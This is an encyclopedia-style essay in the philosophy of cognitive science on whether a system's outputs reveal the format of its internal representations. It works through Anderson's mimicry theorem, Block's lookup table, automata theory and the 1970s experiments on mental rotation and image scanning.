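# Whether a system's outputs reveal the format of its internal representations

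## What is a representational format, and why might outputs seem to reveal it?

A representation is an internal state that a system uses because it carries information about something. Most cognitive scientists think that brains contain representations, and AI researchers also attribute them to artificial neural networks. A representation has a subject matter, such as the layout of a town, and a format, which is the way its structure encodes that subject matter. The format may be like a picture, like a sentence, or like neither. An observer usually can see only the system's outputs, not the format. For example, a person might say "that is red", pick out the paint chip that exactly matches a curtain, or draw a dog, and an image classifier might print the label "dog". Since the 1970s, when psychologists began to argue over whether mental images are picture-like, researchers have tried to infer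 the format of internal states from such outputs, and they still disagree about how much can be inferred this way.

### Content, vehicle, format and process

A visitor wants to walk from a railway station to a library. One friend draws a map of the route. Another writes a list of directions: leave by the north door, walk 200 metres, turn left, walk 300 metres. The map and the list have the same *content*, which the philosopher Ned Block (2023) defines in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* as the way the world has to be for the representation to be accurate. If a new building blocks the route, both become inaccurate.

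The ink marks are the *vehicle*, the physical or computational state that carries the content. In *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023) count only the properties that an interpreter or system is sensitive to, so a map's vehicle includes its printed shapes and colours but not the type of paper. *Format* is the way the vehicle's structure encodes the content. On the map, a line twice as long stands for a stretch of road twice as long. The list doesn't encode distance this way, since "300" takes up as much room as "200".

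Each sheet contains enough information to reconstruct the other. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call such representations informationally equivalent. They are also computationally equivalent if whatever a user can infer easily and quickly from one can be inferred easily and quickly from the other. The map and the list are not computationally equivalent. The visitor can find the straight-line distance from station to library (about 360 metres) by laying a ruler on the map, but needs Pythagoras's theorem to calculate it from the list.

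Simon's *On the Forms of Mental Representation* compares three formats using a rectangle that is twice as long as it is high. One line divides the rectangle into two squares, and another runs from corner to corner. A system could work out that the lines cross inside the rectangle by proving it from axioms, solving a pair of equations for the lines' coordinates, or looking at a drawing. All three methods give the same answer, but for people the proof is generally the hardest and the drawing the easiest. Simon therefore proposed that how easy or difficult a person finds a task is evidence about the format they are using.

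That proposal depends on the fourth element, *process*: the operations that form, transform and read out a representation. Larkin and Simon go as far as to count the processes as part of the representation. It helps to keep them apart here, because every output comes from a vehicle and a process together, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other. Block gives a simple case. A system might record that grass is not green by putting a sentence with the word "not" in a store of beliefs. Or it might put "grass is green" in a separate store whose entries it treats as false. The negation is in the format in one design and in the processing in the other, and the behaviour can be the same. (A proof from the debate over mental images generalises the point to whole systems.)

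### Iconic, analog and discursive formats

Quilty-Dunn, in *Perceptual Pluralism*, compares a photograph of Bob Dylan in a checkered shirt with a sentence that describes him wearing one. Parts of the photograph correspond to parts of Dylan, and parts of those parts correspond to smaller parts, down to the grain of the print. Each part also encodes several properties at once. The patch for the left side of the collar, for example, gives its shape, texture and shade. These are the usual marks of an *iconic* format, an image-like code in which parts or degrees of the representation correspond to parts or degrees of what it represents. In the sentence, by contrast, no part of the name "Bob Dylan" stands for a part of Dylan, and "checkered" stands for a pattern without specifying where the pattern is or what has it. A code like this, built from separable symbols that can recombine, is *discursive*.

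"Language-like" can mean more than that. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town*, list six properties of a language-like mental code:

- discrete constituents
- roles that stay the same whatever fills them, as in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John"
- predicates that apply to arguments
- logical operators such as "not" and "or"
- automatic use in inference
- abstract content

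They treat the six as a cluster that tends to occur together, and think that many of them, perhaps all, are not strictly necessary.

An *analog* code represents a quantity by a magnitude that varies with it. As PhilArchive's *Varieties of Representation* observes, a mercury thermometer and a digital one can represent the same temperature, but only the mercury rises gradually as the air warms. Whether analog codes are also iconic depends on the definition. Block counts them as iconic because his test is whether differences of degree in the representation track and mirror differences of degree in the world. He notes that definitions based on parts exclude such magnitudes. In *Mapping the Visual Icon*, Clarke (2021) treats the two definitions as rival accounts of what makes early vision picture-like and rejects both.

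Which kind of code a system has depends partly on the rule that links its vehicles to their contents. Greenberg (2022), in *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum*, imagines a dial with five settings, from 0 to 180 degrees, that shows whether a tank holds 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 gallons. Under one rule, every 45 degrees adds a gallon. Under another, settings are paired with volumes at random, so that 90 degrees means empty and 0 degrees means four gallons. The dial and the possible contents are the same in both cases, but Greenberg classes the first rule as iconic and the second as symbolic. Someone who has learned what 0 and 45 degrees mean can work out what 90 degrees means only under the first rule. Some representations are mixed, such as a seating chart, which arranges names, which are symbols, in a layout that works like a map.

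Greenberg finds little consensus on what "iconic" means. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani make the more basic objection that pictures, maps and sentences are public objects and may be poor guides to what happens inside a brain or a computer. They define a format by the transformations its vehicles allow, meaning what values the vehicles can take and how a change in one constrains the others. Their example is the place cell, a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when an animal is at a particular spot. People often call the system of place cells a cognitive map, even though neighbouring cells do not stand for neighbouring spots, the links between cells are probabilistic, and there is evidence that the same system also handles non-spatial tasks. If they are right, ruling out a picture-like code does not establish a language-like one.

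### Two ways of being abstract

Outputs, like contents, can be more or less abstract. In *Perceptual Abstraction*, Westfall and Green distinguish two ways in which one property can be more abstract than another. Red is more abstract than scarlet because scarlet is a small region within the larger region of red in the space of colours. Being a dog is abstract in a different way. Shapes and textures are signs that an animal is probably a dog, but being a dog is not a region in the space of shapes or textures. In both cases, the abstract property stays the same while the specific ones vary. Burgundy and scarlet are both red, and a beagle and a German Shepherd are both dogs.

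A representation can contain the information that something is red without having any part that means just "red". Westfall and Green, who take the idea from the philosopher Fred Dretske, compare a detailed photograph of a red house with a sentence about one. The word "red" in the sentence represents redness without specifying a shade, while the regions of the photograph that show that the house is red also show which shade of red it is.

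### Two tempting inferences

An abstract output can seem to show that a system uses an abstract, language-like code. When a person looks at a house and says "red", it is natural to suppose that something inside the person also means red and nothing more specific, and that it is a word-like symbol. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues defend a related but more careful claim. They describe the relation between language-like codes and abstract contents as "non-demonstrative but bidirectional": one should expect such codes to carry abstract contents, and discrete symbols are a natural way to carry them. But their claim is about the content of an internal state, and it takes a further argument to infer a state with that content from a spoken "red".

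Concrete outputs can also seem to reveal a pictorial format, although other formats can be just as detailed. Someone who matches the exact shade of a curtain from memory, or draws a face with the right tilt to the nose, seems to be copying from an image. This inference has some support, since nobody can draw a line without giving it some length and orientation. But a paint manufacturer's code number also specifies a shade precisely, and it looks nothing like the shade.

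### Three devices that sort colours

A toy example tests both inferences. It has 64 hues, numbered 0 to 63 from crimson through orange to yellow, and three devices that each take a colour sample as input and print "red" or "not red".

The threshold device stores the exact hue number and prints "red" if the number is below 32. The sample device permanently stores two reference colours, hue 29 tagged "red" and hue 34 tagged "not red". For each new sample, it stores the sample's distance from each reference and prints the tag of the nearer one. The one-bit device sorts the colour at the sensor and stores only a 1 for red or a 0 for anything else.

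| Device | State after hue 4 | State after hue 11 | State after hue 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 4 | 11 | 40 |
| Sample | distances 25 and 30 | distances 18 and 23 | distances 11 and 6 |
| One-bit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *Output of all three* | "red" | "red" | "not red" |

The devices give the same "red" or "not red" answer for all 64 hues, so their answers can't be used to tell them apart. Yet only the one-bit device has a stored state that means red and nothing more specific. The threshold device stores a number that is as specific as possible, and the category first appears in the readout rule. Westfall and Green use the term "implicit abstraction" for sensitivity to a category without a separate label for it. Even the one-bit device offers little support for inferring a language-like code, because a lone bit has nothing to combine with and so has no predicate or argument. Quilty-Dunn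 and colleagues similarly argue that a single unstructured node in a neural network could stand for the proposition that John smokes without giving the network a code with the structure of a sentence.

Suppose the tester instead shows each device two red samples, one after the other, takes both away, and asks whether they were the same red. The threshold device compares 4 with 11 and answers no. The sample device can also answer correctly, because no two hues have the same pair of distances. The one-bit device has a 1 for each sample, as it would if the tester had shown hue 4 twice. It therefore can't distinguish different reds from repeats, and if half the pairs are repeats, it will be right half the time. A device that reliably answers correctly can't have the one-bit design, but it could have either of the other two.

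The test has not separated the other two or shown that either is picture-like. The threshold device would pass whether an engineer built it with a voltage that rises smoothly with the hue, which would be an analog code, or with the digits "11" in a register, which would be a discursive one.

### Detail that follows the input and detail that does not

The *mutual information* between two variables, written I(X;Y), is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, states that if X influences Z only through Y, then I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;Z). As Xie puts it in lecture notes on information theory, "no clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." If X is a system's input, Y its internal state and Z its output, then the output cannot carry more information about the input than the internal state does.

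If the 64 hues are equally likely, specifying one takes six bits. The answer "red" or "not red" carries one bit, so the state must have held at least one bit, which is true of all three devices. If a device then reproduces the exact hue every time, its output carries six bits about the input, so its state must have held at least six. Output detail that tracks the input therefore sets a minimum on what the system has stored, but not a maximum, because readout can discard information, as the threshold device does whenever it prints "red".

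The bound assumes that the input reaches the output only through the stored state, which is why the tester has to take the samples away before asking. A device that can look at the sample again doesn't need to store anything. The bound applies to the amount of information, regardless of format. A voltage with 64 levels, six binary digits and the sample device's pair of distances all carry the same six bits about the hue.

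Some detail in an output does not come from the input. If the one-bit device is connected to a printer that paints a patch of hue 10 whenever the bit is 1, the patch has an exact shade, but hue 4 and hue 30 produce the same patch. If the printer instead chooses a red at random, the patches vary but still reveal only the one bit. Similarly, when a person is asked to draw a red apple with coloured pencils, the drawing must have some shade, whether or not the person had one in mind beforehand. An experimenter can test whether a detail comes from the input by varying it there, for example by showing apples of different reds, and seeing whether the drawings change with it.

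Simon describes a human case that is harder to interpret. People imagine painting one face of a cube red and two other faces blue, then cutting the cube into smaller ones. Afterwards they can say which face they painted red, although the instructions didn't specify it. Simon concludes that building the image gives it a particular orientation. That may well be right, but people could also settle on an orientation only when asked and give the same answer.

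### The parts of a neural network

An artificial neural network also goes from input to state to output, but it passes through many states in sequence. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels. A *layer* multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results in various combinations, and applies a simple non-linear function. The resulting list of numbers is the layer's *activation*. The last layer converts its scores into *output probabilities*, which sum to one. An image classifier might give a photograph 0.97 for "dog" and 0.02 for "wolf", while a language model gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on examples. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the network's representations therefore emerge without explicit programming, and no engineer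 has chosen their format.

Activations are the natural candidates for vehicles. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses the distinction between vehicle and content to limit what can be concluded from a successful transfer of activations between models, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) asks what makes an activation represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. If each layer takes input only from the one before it, the data-processing inequality implies that the output probabilities cannot carry more information about the image than any layer's activations do, though they can carry more than the winning label. For example, a network may give "dog" a probability of 0.97 for one beagle and 0.91 for another, and recording only the word "dog" loses that difference.

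## Can systems with different formats behave identically?

The threshold device and the sample device sort colours identically, although one stores a hue number and the other stores two distances. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) proved that for almost any theory of what a mind stores and how it uses that information, it is easy to construct a rival theory with a different format that predicts the same responses and response times.

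John Anderson, a psychologist then at Yale, was writing about mental images. Some psychologists held that people store what they see in a spatial, picture-like code and what they read in a separate verbal one. Others, including Anderson, had argued that people store both as *propositions*, which are abstract units that are built according to rules and can be true or false. His proof supported neither view, because an experiment tests a representation only together with the processes that use it.

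### Building the mimic

Anderson describes a theory by its set of possible internal states and three kinds of process. Encoding (E) turns a stimulus (S) into an internal state, transformation (T) turns one internal state into another, and decoding (D) turns an internal state into a response. When several states jointly produce a new one, Anderson treats the combination as a single state, so the scheme also covers systems that combine current perception with memory.

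The rival theory has states in another format and its own encoding, E\*. Anderson assumes a translation, f, that takes each of the original's states to a state of the rival. A computation must be able to reverse the translation (the reverse is written f⁻¹), and translating the rival's encoding of any stimulus back must give the original's encoding of it:

E(S) = f⁻¹(E\*(S))

Anderson calls this condition "preservation of internal distinctions". If the original system encodes two stimuli differently, the rival must too, because otherwise f⁻¹ would have to map one of the rival's states to two of the original's.

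The rival's other processes follow from the translation:

T\* = f T f⁻¹
D\* = D f⁻¹

The functions in each formula apply from right to left. To transform a state, the rival translates it into the original's format, applies the original's transformation and translates the result back. To respond, it translates its state into the original's format and applies the original's decoding.

Suppose T takes the original from state I to state J. The rival starts in f(I). Applying f⁻¹ gives I, applying T gives J, and applying f gives f(J), so the rival's new state is the translation of the original's. The same holds for every later step. If the original responds with D(J), the rival responds with D(f⁻¹(f(J))), which is also D(J).

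The colour devices are a small example. For hue 11, the threshold device stores 11 and the sample device stores the distances 18 and 23. Here f computes the distances and f⁻¹ recovers the hue. The sample device prints the tag of the nearer reference colour. This process is shorter than the one given by the formula for D\*, which recovers the 11 and checks whether it is below 32. Anderson makes the same point about his formulas, which prove that a mimicking process exists but not that it is the simplest one.

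Mimicry can also work in only one direction. The threshold device can mimic the one-bit device, but the one-bit device cannot mimic the threshold device, as the test with two reds shows. Anderson argues that propositions and a combination of pictures and words can each mimic the other, because propositions can express any well-specified information. For example, propositions can fully describe a picture made of filled and empty squares with one statement per square, such as "the square in row 3, column 7 is filled".

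### Deciding whether a tilted R is reversed

Anderson applied the proof to a task that the psychologists Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard used in 1973, in which people decide whether a tilted letter, such as an R, is normal or a mirror image. In the picture-like model, the internal state is a grid of 1s and 0s that copies the display. The model turns the grid by a small angle at each time step until the letter is upright. Anderson assumes, as others had, that the system can tell from some features that a letter is upright before it has recognised the letter. The model then measures how well the filled squares match a stored upright R, and answers "normal" if the match is close enough.

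The propositional model stores a description of the letter. One proposition defines the R by its six line segments. Others give each segment's shape, end points and length, the angles between straight segments, and the direction of each key point relative to the letter's axis. The model encodes a display by finding the lines in it and describing them, which computer programs could already do for clean displays with few types of line.

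Because the grid copies the display, the translation f from grid to description is the same operation as this line-finding. Taken literally, the formula for T\* requires the model to redraw the grid from the description, turn it, and find the lines again. The model can skip these steps and adjust the directions of the key points directly, because only those change when a letter turns. The lengths of its lines and the angles between them stay the same.

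| | Grid model | Description model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state | 1s and 0s for filled and empty squares | propositions about lines, lengths and angles |
| Encoding | copy the display | find the lines and describe them |
| One step of transformation | turn the grid by a small angle | change the direction values by the same angle |
| Decoding | compare squares with a stored upright R | compare values with a stored description of an upright R |

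For example, suppose the tip of the leg of an upright R lies 140 degrees clockwise from vertical, as seen from a fixed point on the letter. In an upright mirror image, it lies at 220 degrees. Tilting the letter 60 degrees clockwise changes these values to 200 and 280 degrees. Both models then take twelve steps of 5 degrees to bring the letter upright. The description model ends with a value of 140 for a normal R and 220 for a mirror image, and answers accordingly.

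The two models agree because a letter and its mirror image differ so much. Anderson notes that if the task had been to distinguish very similar shapes, the theorist would have had to ensure that both models measured similarity in the same way. Errors could also distinguish the short version of the description model from the grid model. A grid of squares can't turn by exactly 5 degrees, so some filled squares have to move to the nearest available position, and small distortions build up. Changing a number from 200 to 195 adds no such distortion. To reproduce the grid's distortions, the description has to record them, square by square if necessary.

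### How long each step takes

The mimic also has to match the original's response times. The two systems pass through corresponding states, so their times will match if each step of the mimic takes as long as the corresponding step of the original. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument, because the formula for T\* has three operations where the original has one.

Suppose the grid model takes 10 milliseconds to turn the letter by 5 degrees, and each translation between formats takes 3. A mimic that follows the formula and turns the grid at the same speed needs 16 milliseconds per step, because each step includes two translations. For a letter tilted by 60 degrees, it takes 192 milliseconds, while the original takes 120. To keep up, it has to turn the grid by 5 degrees in 4 milliseconds. Anderson allows this kind of speed-up. He says knowledge of the brain might rule it out, but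 nobody had enough of it. He also thought the problem rarely arises in practice, because a simpler process, such as changing the direction values, is usually available.

Another objection to the simpler process is that a computer can change a number by 60 degrees as quickly as by 5, so nothing requires it to go in small steps. Stephen Kosslyn and James Pomerantz, who favoured picture-like images, had argued that gradual rotation doesn't follow from the basic ideas of a propositional theory. Anderson replied that it doesn't follow from a grid either, because a program can compute a turn of 180 degrees on a grid in as many machine cycles as a turn of 1 degree. Both theories therefore need an extra assumption that rotation is gradual, and the observed times support that assumption without favouring either format.

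This reply is sound, but the two theories explain the times equally well only while theorists are free to choose the operations and speeds in each. If researchers could establish separately how long a brain takes to rotate a grid or change a number, the times would be stronger evidence.

### What Anderson thought other evidence could decide

Anderson thought that evidence other than behaviour was possible. He thought that if someone found a grid of activity on the brain's surface that matched a picture, it would be unreasonable to keep doubting that the brain used a grid. But no neuroscientist had found anything so direct. The main physiological evidence in 1978 was that the right half of the brain does better on spatial tasks and the left half on verbal ones. This difference is compatible with propositions on both sides, or with a single store of propositions and different procedures on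 each side.

Anderson favoured the explanation based on procedures because of an experiment by Patterson and Bradshaw (1975). People memorised faces and then compared them with test faces. They did better with test faces shown to the right half of the brain when the comparison was easy, and with those shown to the left half when it was difficult. Since they had learned the faces in the same way in both cases, the difference seemed to come from what each half of the brain did with them.

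Anderson had more hope for parsimony, the preference for theories with fewer assumptions. If people store words and pictures in one code, the same laws of memory should apply to both. A theorist could explain away one exception, but many would make a single code implausible. Even then, the evidence would show only that there are two codes, not that one of them is picture-like.

Anderson, however, found it plausible on grounds of efficiency that people have three codes. He drew an analogy with INTERLISP, a programming language of the time, which had lists for symbolic structures, arrays for spatial data and strings for sequences, because lists alone made some operations very slow. But efficiency, too, depends on the processes available. Kosslyn and Pomerantz had suggested that a map is best for checking whether three cities lie on a straight line, and a chart of distances for finding the length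 of a flight with a stop. Anderson pointed out that a chart can also be used to check whether the cities lie on a line, by seeing whether two of the distances add up to the third. Someone who found addition hard could measure the flight on the map with a marked string.

It is also risky to assume that the brain is efficient. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, cites a 1966 experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg. People saw a list of one to six digits, then a single digit, and said whether it had been on the list. They took longer when the list was longer, but the digit's position on the list made no difference. Sternberg's results suggest that people go through the whole list even after they have found the digit, which is wasteful.

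In Anderson's view, psychologists could make progress without finding the true format. They could build a model that accounts for a wide range of behaviour and accept that others would do equally well. If an experiment refutes the model, it refutes all its equivalents too. The later paper *Modelling mental imagery in the ACT-R cognitive architecture* takes much the same approach. It adds operations such as rotating and stretching shapes to a successor of Anderson's general model of cognition. The resulting model closely fits the times people take to rotate or scan mental images. By Anderson's argument, this fit supports the combination of spatial states and operations, not the states alone.

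### The replies of Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, accepted that Anderson had proved a theorem but denied that it supported Anderson's conclusions. He listed several fallacies, including the assumption that a reversible function connects the states of rival theories. He argued that differences in representation can produce qualitative differences in performance, and that analog, picture-like theories seem to differ from propositional ones in this way.

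The assumption matters. If one system stores a picture of a room and another stores only "the lamp is beside the chair", no function can recover from the sentence whether the lamp was on the left, so the systems will answer that question differently. Anderson's method for finding f is also incomplete. It finds a stimulus that would put the original system in a given state, then encodes that stimulus as the rival would. It does not cover states that arise only through T, so the theorist has to supply a translation for those separately.

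An analog code uses smoothly varying magnitudes, but Anderson observes that any real system can respond only to differences above some minimum size. This limits the information in each magnitude, so a long enough symbol can carry the same amount.

Zenon Pylyshyn, who favoured propositions, rejected Anderson's conclusion on different grounds. In *Rules and Representations* (1988), he called claims of indeterminacy "inherently boring". Like the linguist Noam Chomsky, he thought that a claim about what is in someone's head is an ordinary scientific hypothesis. Other sciences also have data that fit more than one theory, and physicists don't conclude that there is no fact about which one is true. A claim can be true or false before anyone knows how to test it. This is a good answer to someone who merely points out that an unknown rival theory might fit the data, but it is less effective against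 Anderson, who gave a method for constructing the rival.

Pylyshyn's more specific reply was that cognitive scientists want to know how a system produces its responses, not just which responses it produces. Two theories are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are *strongly equivalent* if they also describe the same process. Buller illustrates the difference with two rules for computing a number from n, which he takes from the philosopher Owen Flanagan:

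(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n
(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + (2n − n)

Both rules give 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the first six whole numbers, and they agree for every other number. But a computer following the longer rule doubles n and then subtracts n, while one following the shorter rule skips both steps.

How much strong equivalence helps distinguish formats depends on how finely one describes the process. Buller defines strong equivalence as a one-to-one match between the intermediate states of two procedures, with matching transitions between states. Anderson's construction can meet this definition if the states on either side of T\* count as successive steps. The difference in format appears only in a more detailed description that includes the translations inside T\* or the parts of each state. Pylyshyn allows several levels of detail. At the finest, even the individual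 symbols in a theory's rules and the relations between them must correspond to something in the system.

Response times can help at these finer levels, provided that the process itself generates them. Pylyshyn imagines two theories that predict the same times. The first calculates them from an equation added for the purpose, while in the second they reflect the number of operations the system performs. Most psychologists would prefer the second. In Sternberg's task, a search that stops when it finds the digit gives the same yes-or-no answers as one that always continues to the end. But if each comparison takes the same time, only the search that stops early should be faster for digits near the start of the list. Sternberg found no such advantage, which counts against a search that stops early. The result doesn't rule out other processes, such as checking all the digits at once, but more slowly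 when there are more of them. According to Anderson, behaviour might also fail to settle whether processing is one-at-a-time or simultaneous.

The constraint is strongest when the basic operations are fixed in advance. Pylyshyn's *Computation and cognition* (1980) distinguishes the mind's *functional architecture*, its fixed set of basic capacities, from the representations and procedures it uses on a given occasion. As a test, he proposed that a person's beliefs, goals and knowledge cannot influence how a fixed capacity works. If people rotated an imagined letter faster because they believed it was light, the speed of rotation would not be a fixed capacity. Researchers would have to establish the architecture independently, so that nobody could adjust it to fit each new result.

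Buller accepts the aim but thinks response times can't achieve it alone. He argues that response times can favour one computational theory over another only if each type of computational state corresponds to a type of brain state. If the same computational step could run on many kinds of brain process, it might have no characteristic duration for an experiment to detect. He therefore thinks research into mental procedures has to go together with research into the brain.

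Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). The mathematical core of his theorem survives their objections. If a recoding preserves every distinction, and theorists may choose any operations at any speed, neither responses nor response times can identify the format. His broader conclusion about mental images is less secure because it depends on theorists always having that freedom. Independent evidence about the architecture would limit that freedom and could rule out many rival theories, though it might not leave only one.

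### Block's lookup table

Anderson's mimic passes through a counterpart of each of the original's states, but identical behaviour doesn't require even that much similarity. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation and yet differ so much inside that only one is intelligent.

Block imagines meeting Martians who behave just as humans do but have different psychological mechanisms. Humans might store information in something like English and have rules for drawing inferences from English sentences. Martians might first translate everything into a code that makes the logical form of each sentence explicit, which takes extra work but makes the inference rules simpler. Block thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that the Martians are intelligent just because of this difference.

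Ned Block's extreme case is a machine that converses by typed messages. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation that could fit into, say, an hour. When the other person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Nobody could build it. If the person could choose from 1,000 remarks at each of only ten turns, the programmers would have to prepare for 10³⁰ sequences of remarks. But it is still logically possible for a table to produce the same answers.

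Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, describes a version that controls a human body. A computer replaces the brain and contains a vast set of numbered spreadsheets. At each moment, it looks up the signals from the body's senses in the first column of the open sheet. The second column gives the signals to send to the muscles, and the third gives the number of the sheet to open next. Because the computer does this at every moment, it reproduces hesitations as well as words, with each pause stored as a series of entries that keep the mouth still.

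The number of the open sheet contains all the information about the past that affects what the body will do next. But its digits don't correspond to parts of past events, as the parts of a picture would, and they don't combine into anything like a sentence. A programmer could renumber all the sheets at random and update the third column to match without changing the body's behaviour.

Philosophers disagree about what this shows about intelligence. Block concludes that the conversation machine has none. *Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees, but argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, reveals this. Pelczar argues that internal wiring makes no difference to cognition, so any system with the same input-output relations as a brain has the same beliefs as that brain. Even if he is right, the table and the brain might encode a shared belief, such as that voles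 are mammals, in completely different formats.

### What complete behaviour does fix

Automata theory, the mathematical study of simple machines that move between states, shows that behaviour can still reveal something about a system's internal structure. Edward Moore laid the groundwork in his 1956 paper *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*. John Myhill and Anil Nerode soon followed with the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which states the central idea for machines that accept or reject sequences of symbols.

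Two histories of inputs are equivalent if any further inputs would produce the same outputs after both. If some further inputs would produce different outputs, the machine must be in different states after the two histories, because it would respond identically from the same state. The number of groups of equivalent histories is therefore the smallest number of states that can produce the behaviour. When that number is finite, all the smallest machines that produce the behaviour have the same transitions and outputs, and differ only in the names of their states.

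For example, suppose a lamp flashes on every third press of a button. After one press or four, it will next flash on the second press from now. After two presses or five, it will flash on the very next one. After none or three, it will flash on the third. There are three groups, so any device that behaves this way needs at least three states. But it could keep count with a wheel that turns 120 degrees at each press, with the binary codes 00, 01 and 10, or with three written words. The behaviour determines how the states follow one another, but not what they are made of or how they encode the count. (Related theorems for neural networks establish how far outputs fix activations.)

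The test with two reds works the same way. For any two of the 64 hues, there is a second sample that would require different answers, so a device that always answers correctly must have at least 64 possible states after the first sample. The hue numbers and the pairs of distances both meet this requirement, and Anderson's f maps one set of states to the other.

A real device may also have more states than it needs. A wheel with twelve positions can run the lamp, and so can a table with a separate sheet for each number of presses up to a million, as long as nobody presses the button more than a million times. A device's complete behaviour identifies the smallest machine that could produce it, which may not be the machine the device actually uses.

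No one observes a system's complete behaviour. Moore proved that for any finite set of tests on a machine, a different machine would have given the same results. After 1,000 presses, the three-state lamp has behaved exactly like one that will fail to flash on press 1,002. If the tester can restart the device and knows an upper limit on its number of states, a finite set of tests is enough to determine its complete behaviour. But the tester can't get that limit from the outputs, so they need to know something about how the device is built.

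## Did response times show that mental images are picture-like?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*, the imagery literature uses "mental image" both for the experience of seeing something in the mind's eye and for a picture-like representation that supposedly causes it. Hardly anyone now denies the experience, so the dispute is about the representation. In the 1970s, psychologists who believed in the representation relied heavily on response times. By Anderson's theorem, a theorist can always construct a system without pictures that matches a picture-based system's response times on every task. But if one theory predicts a pattern of times, and supporters of its rival have to adjust their own theory to fit, the pattern still favours the first theory.

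### Turning shapes and crossing an island

In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings each. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. Half the pairs showed the same object twice, usually at different angles, and the other half showed an object and its mirror image, which no rotation could make match. People pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different". Because the mirror images had the same parts, nobody could answer by spotting a feature that only one object had.

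When the objects were the same, the average response time rose in a straight line with the angle between them. It went from about 1 second at 0 degrees to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. The average speed was roughly 60 degrees per second, which gives an approximate rule:

time in seconds = 1 + angle / 60

A difference of 60 degrees therefore takes about 2 seconds, and a difference of 120 degrees takes about 3 seconds. People made errors on only 3.2 per cent of trials. All eight said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other, and that they could do this only up to a certain speed.

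A real object turning at a steady speed passes through every angle on the way, so a larger turn takes proportionally longer. The straight-line relation between angle and response time suggested that something in the mind also passes through the angles in between. It seems to have represented a solid object rather than the flat drawing on the card. Half of the "same" pairs differed by a turn in the plane of the page, like a photograph turned on a table. The others differed by a turn in depth, which changes the shape of the drawing itself, and people were no slower with these.

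Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser (1978) looked for a similar effect of distance in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*. Eleven students memorised a map of an imaginary island with seven locations, including a hut, a well and a lake. They practised until they could draw each location to within 0.64 cm of its true position. They then pictured the map without seeing it and focused on one location. When they heard the name of another, they imagined a black speck flying there in a straight line, as fast as it could while still being visible, and pressed a button when it arrived. The seven locations make 21 pairs, each a different distance apart. Average response time rose with distance, and the correlation between them was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

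The students might have been working through a list of places, with distant places further apart on the list. To test this, Kosslyn and colleagues had another twelve students imagine three letters on a line and look for one of them, starting from one end. They varied the distance to the letter separately from the number of letters in between. The search took longer when the letter was further away and when there were more letters in between, and distance mattered even when there were none. An ordinary ordered list doesn't include distances, so it doesn't explain this result.

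Larger images should also take longer to cross. Sixteen students imagined simple faces at different sizes and moved their attention from the mouth to the eyes. For correct "yes" answers about half-size faces, each extra 2.54 cm between mouth and eyes on the original drawing added an average of 109 milliseconds. If full-size images were twice as tall, the same distance should have added about 218 milliseconds. Full-size images did take longer, but the times fit neither this prediction nor one that assumed students had halved the area instead of the height. They did fit the average of the two predictions, and the researchers suggested that students had used some compromise. Because the researchers proposed this only after seeing the times, the experiment is weaker evidence that images have an exact scale than that larger images take longer to cross.

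### Simulating what it would be like to see

In *Mental imagery*, Pylyshyn (2002) describes a box that emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, except after a certain group of four. The pulses are Morse code for English words, and the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c", so an engineer wouldn't find the reason for it in the wiring. If the box transmitted words in another language, the pattern would change even though the wiring stayed the same.

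Pylyshyn thinks the scanning times have a similar explanation. When people imagine looking from the hut to the well, they simulate looking at a real map, drawing on what they know about doing that, including that it takes longer to get to things further away. He calls this *tacit knowledge* because people can't always put it into words. Similarly, someone who vividly imagines a performance of the Minute Waltz should take about a minute. If they finish in ten seconds, they haven't done what the experimenter asked. The time reflects what they know about the piece, so it isn't evidence about the format in which they imagine music.

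By Pylyshyn's test for a fixed capacity, the effect of distance isn't built into the imagery system if changing how people understand the task removes it. Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon showed people a map with a light at each location, where each light went off as the next came on. People then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the next light. Their response times were unrelated to the distance between the lights. In another experiment, people focused on one place on an imagined map, heard the name of a second, and gave the compass direction from the second place back to the first. They had to consult the layout and take the viewpoint of the second place, but they had no reason to imagine travelling there. Distance again had no effect on response times.

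Kosslyn and colleagues had already found that instructions matter. They asked eleven other students to focus on one place on the island and then say as quickly as possible whether a second place was on the map, without having to consult the image. The correlation between distance and response time was only 0.09. They took this control to show that distance affects response time only when people scan an image. Kosslyn later made a similar point in reply to Pylyshyn, saying that nobody had claimed that people always scan. He argued that items can "pop out" of a mental image just as they can in a real scene.

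That answer is consistent, but it weakens the original argument. If people can jump from one place to another, the format does not force them to take longer over greater distances. The remaining evidence is that people who set out to scan take longer to go further, which both theories predict.

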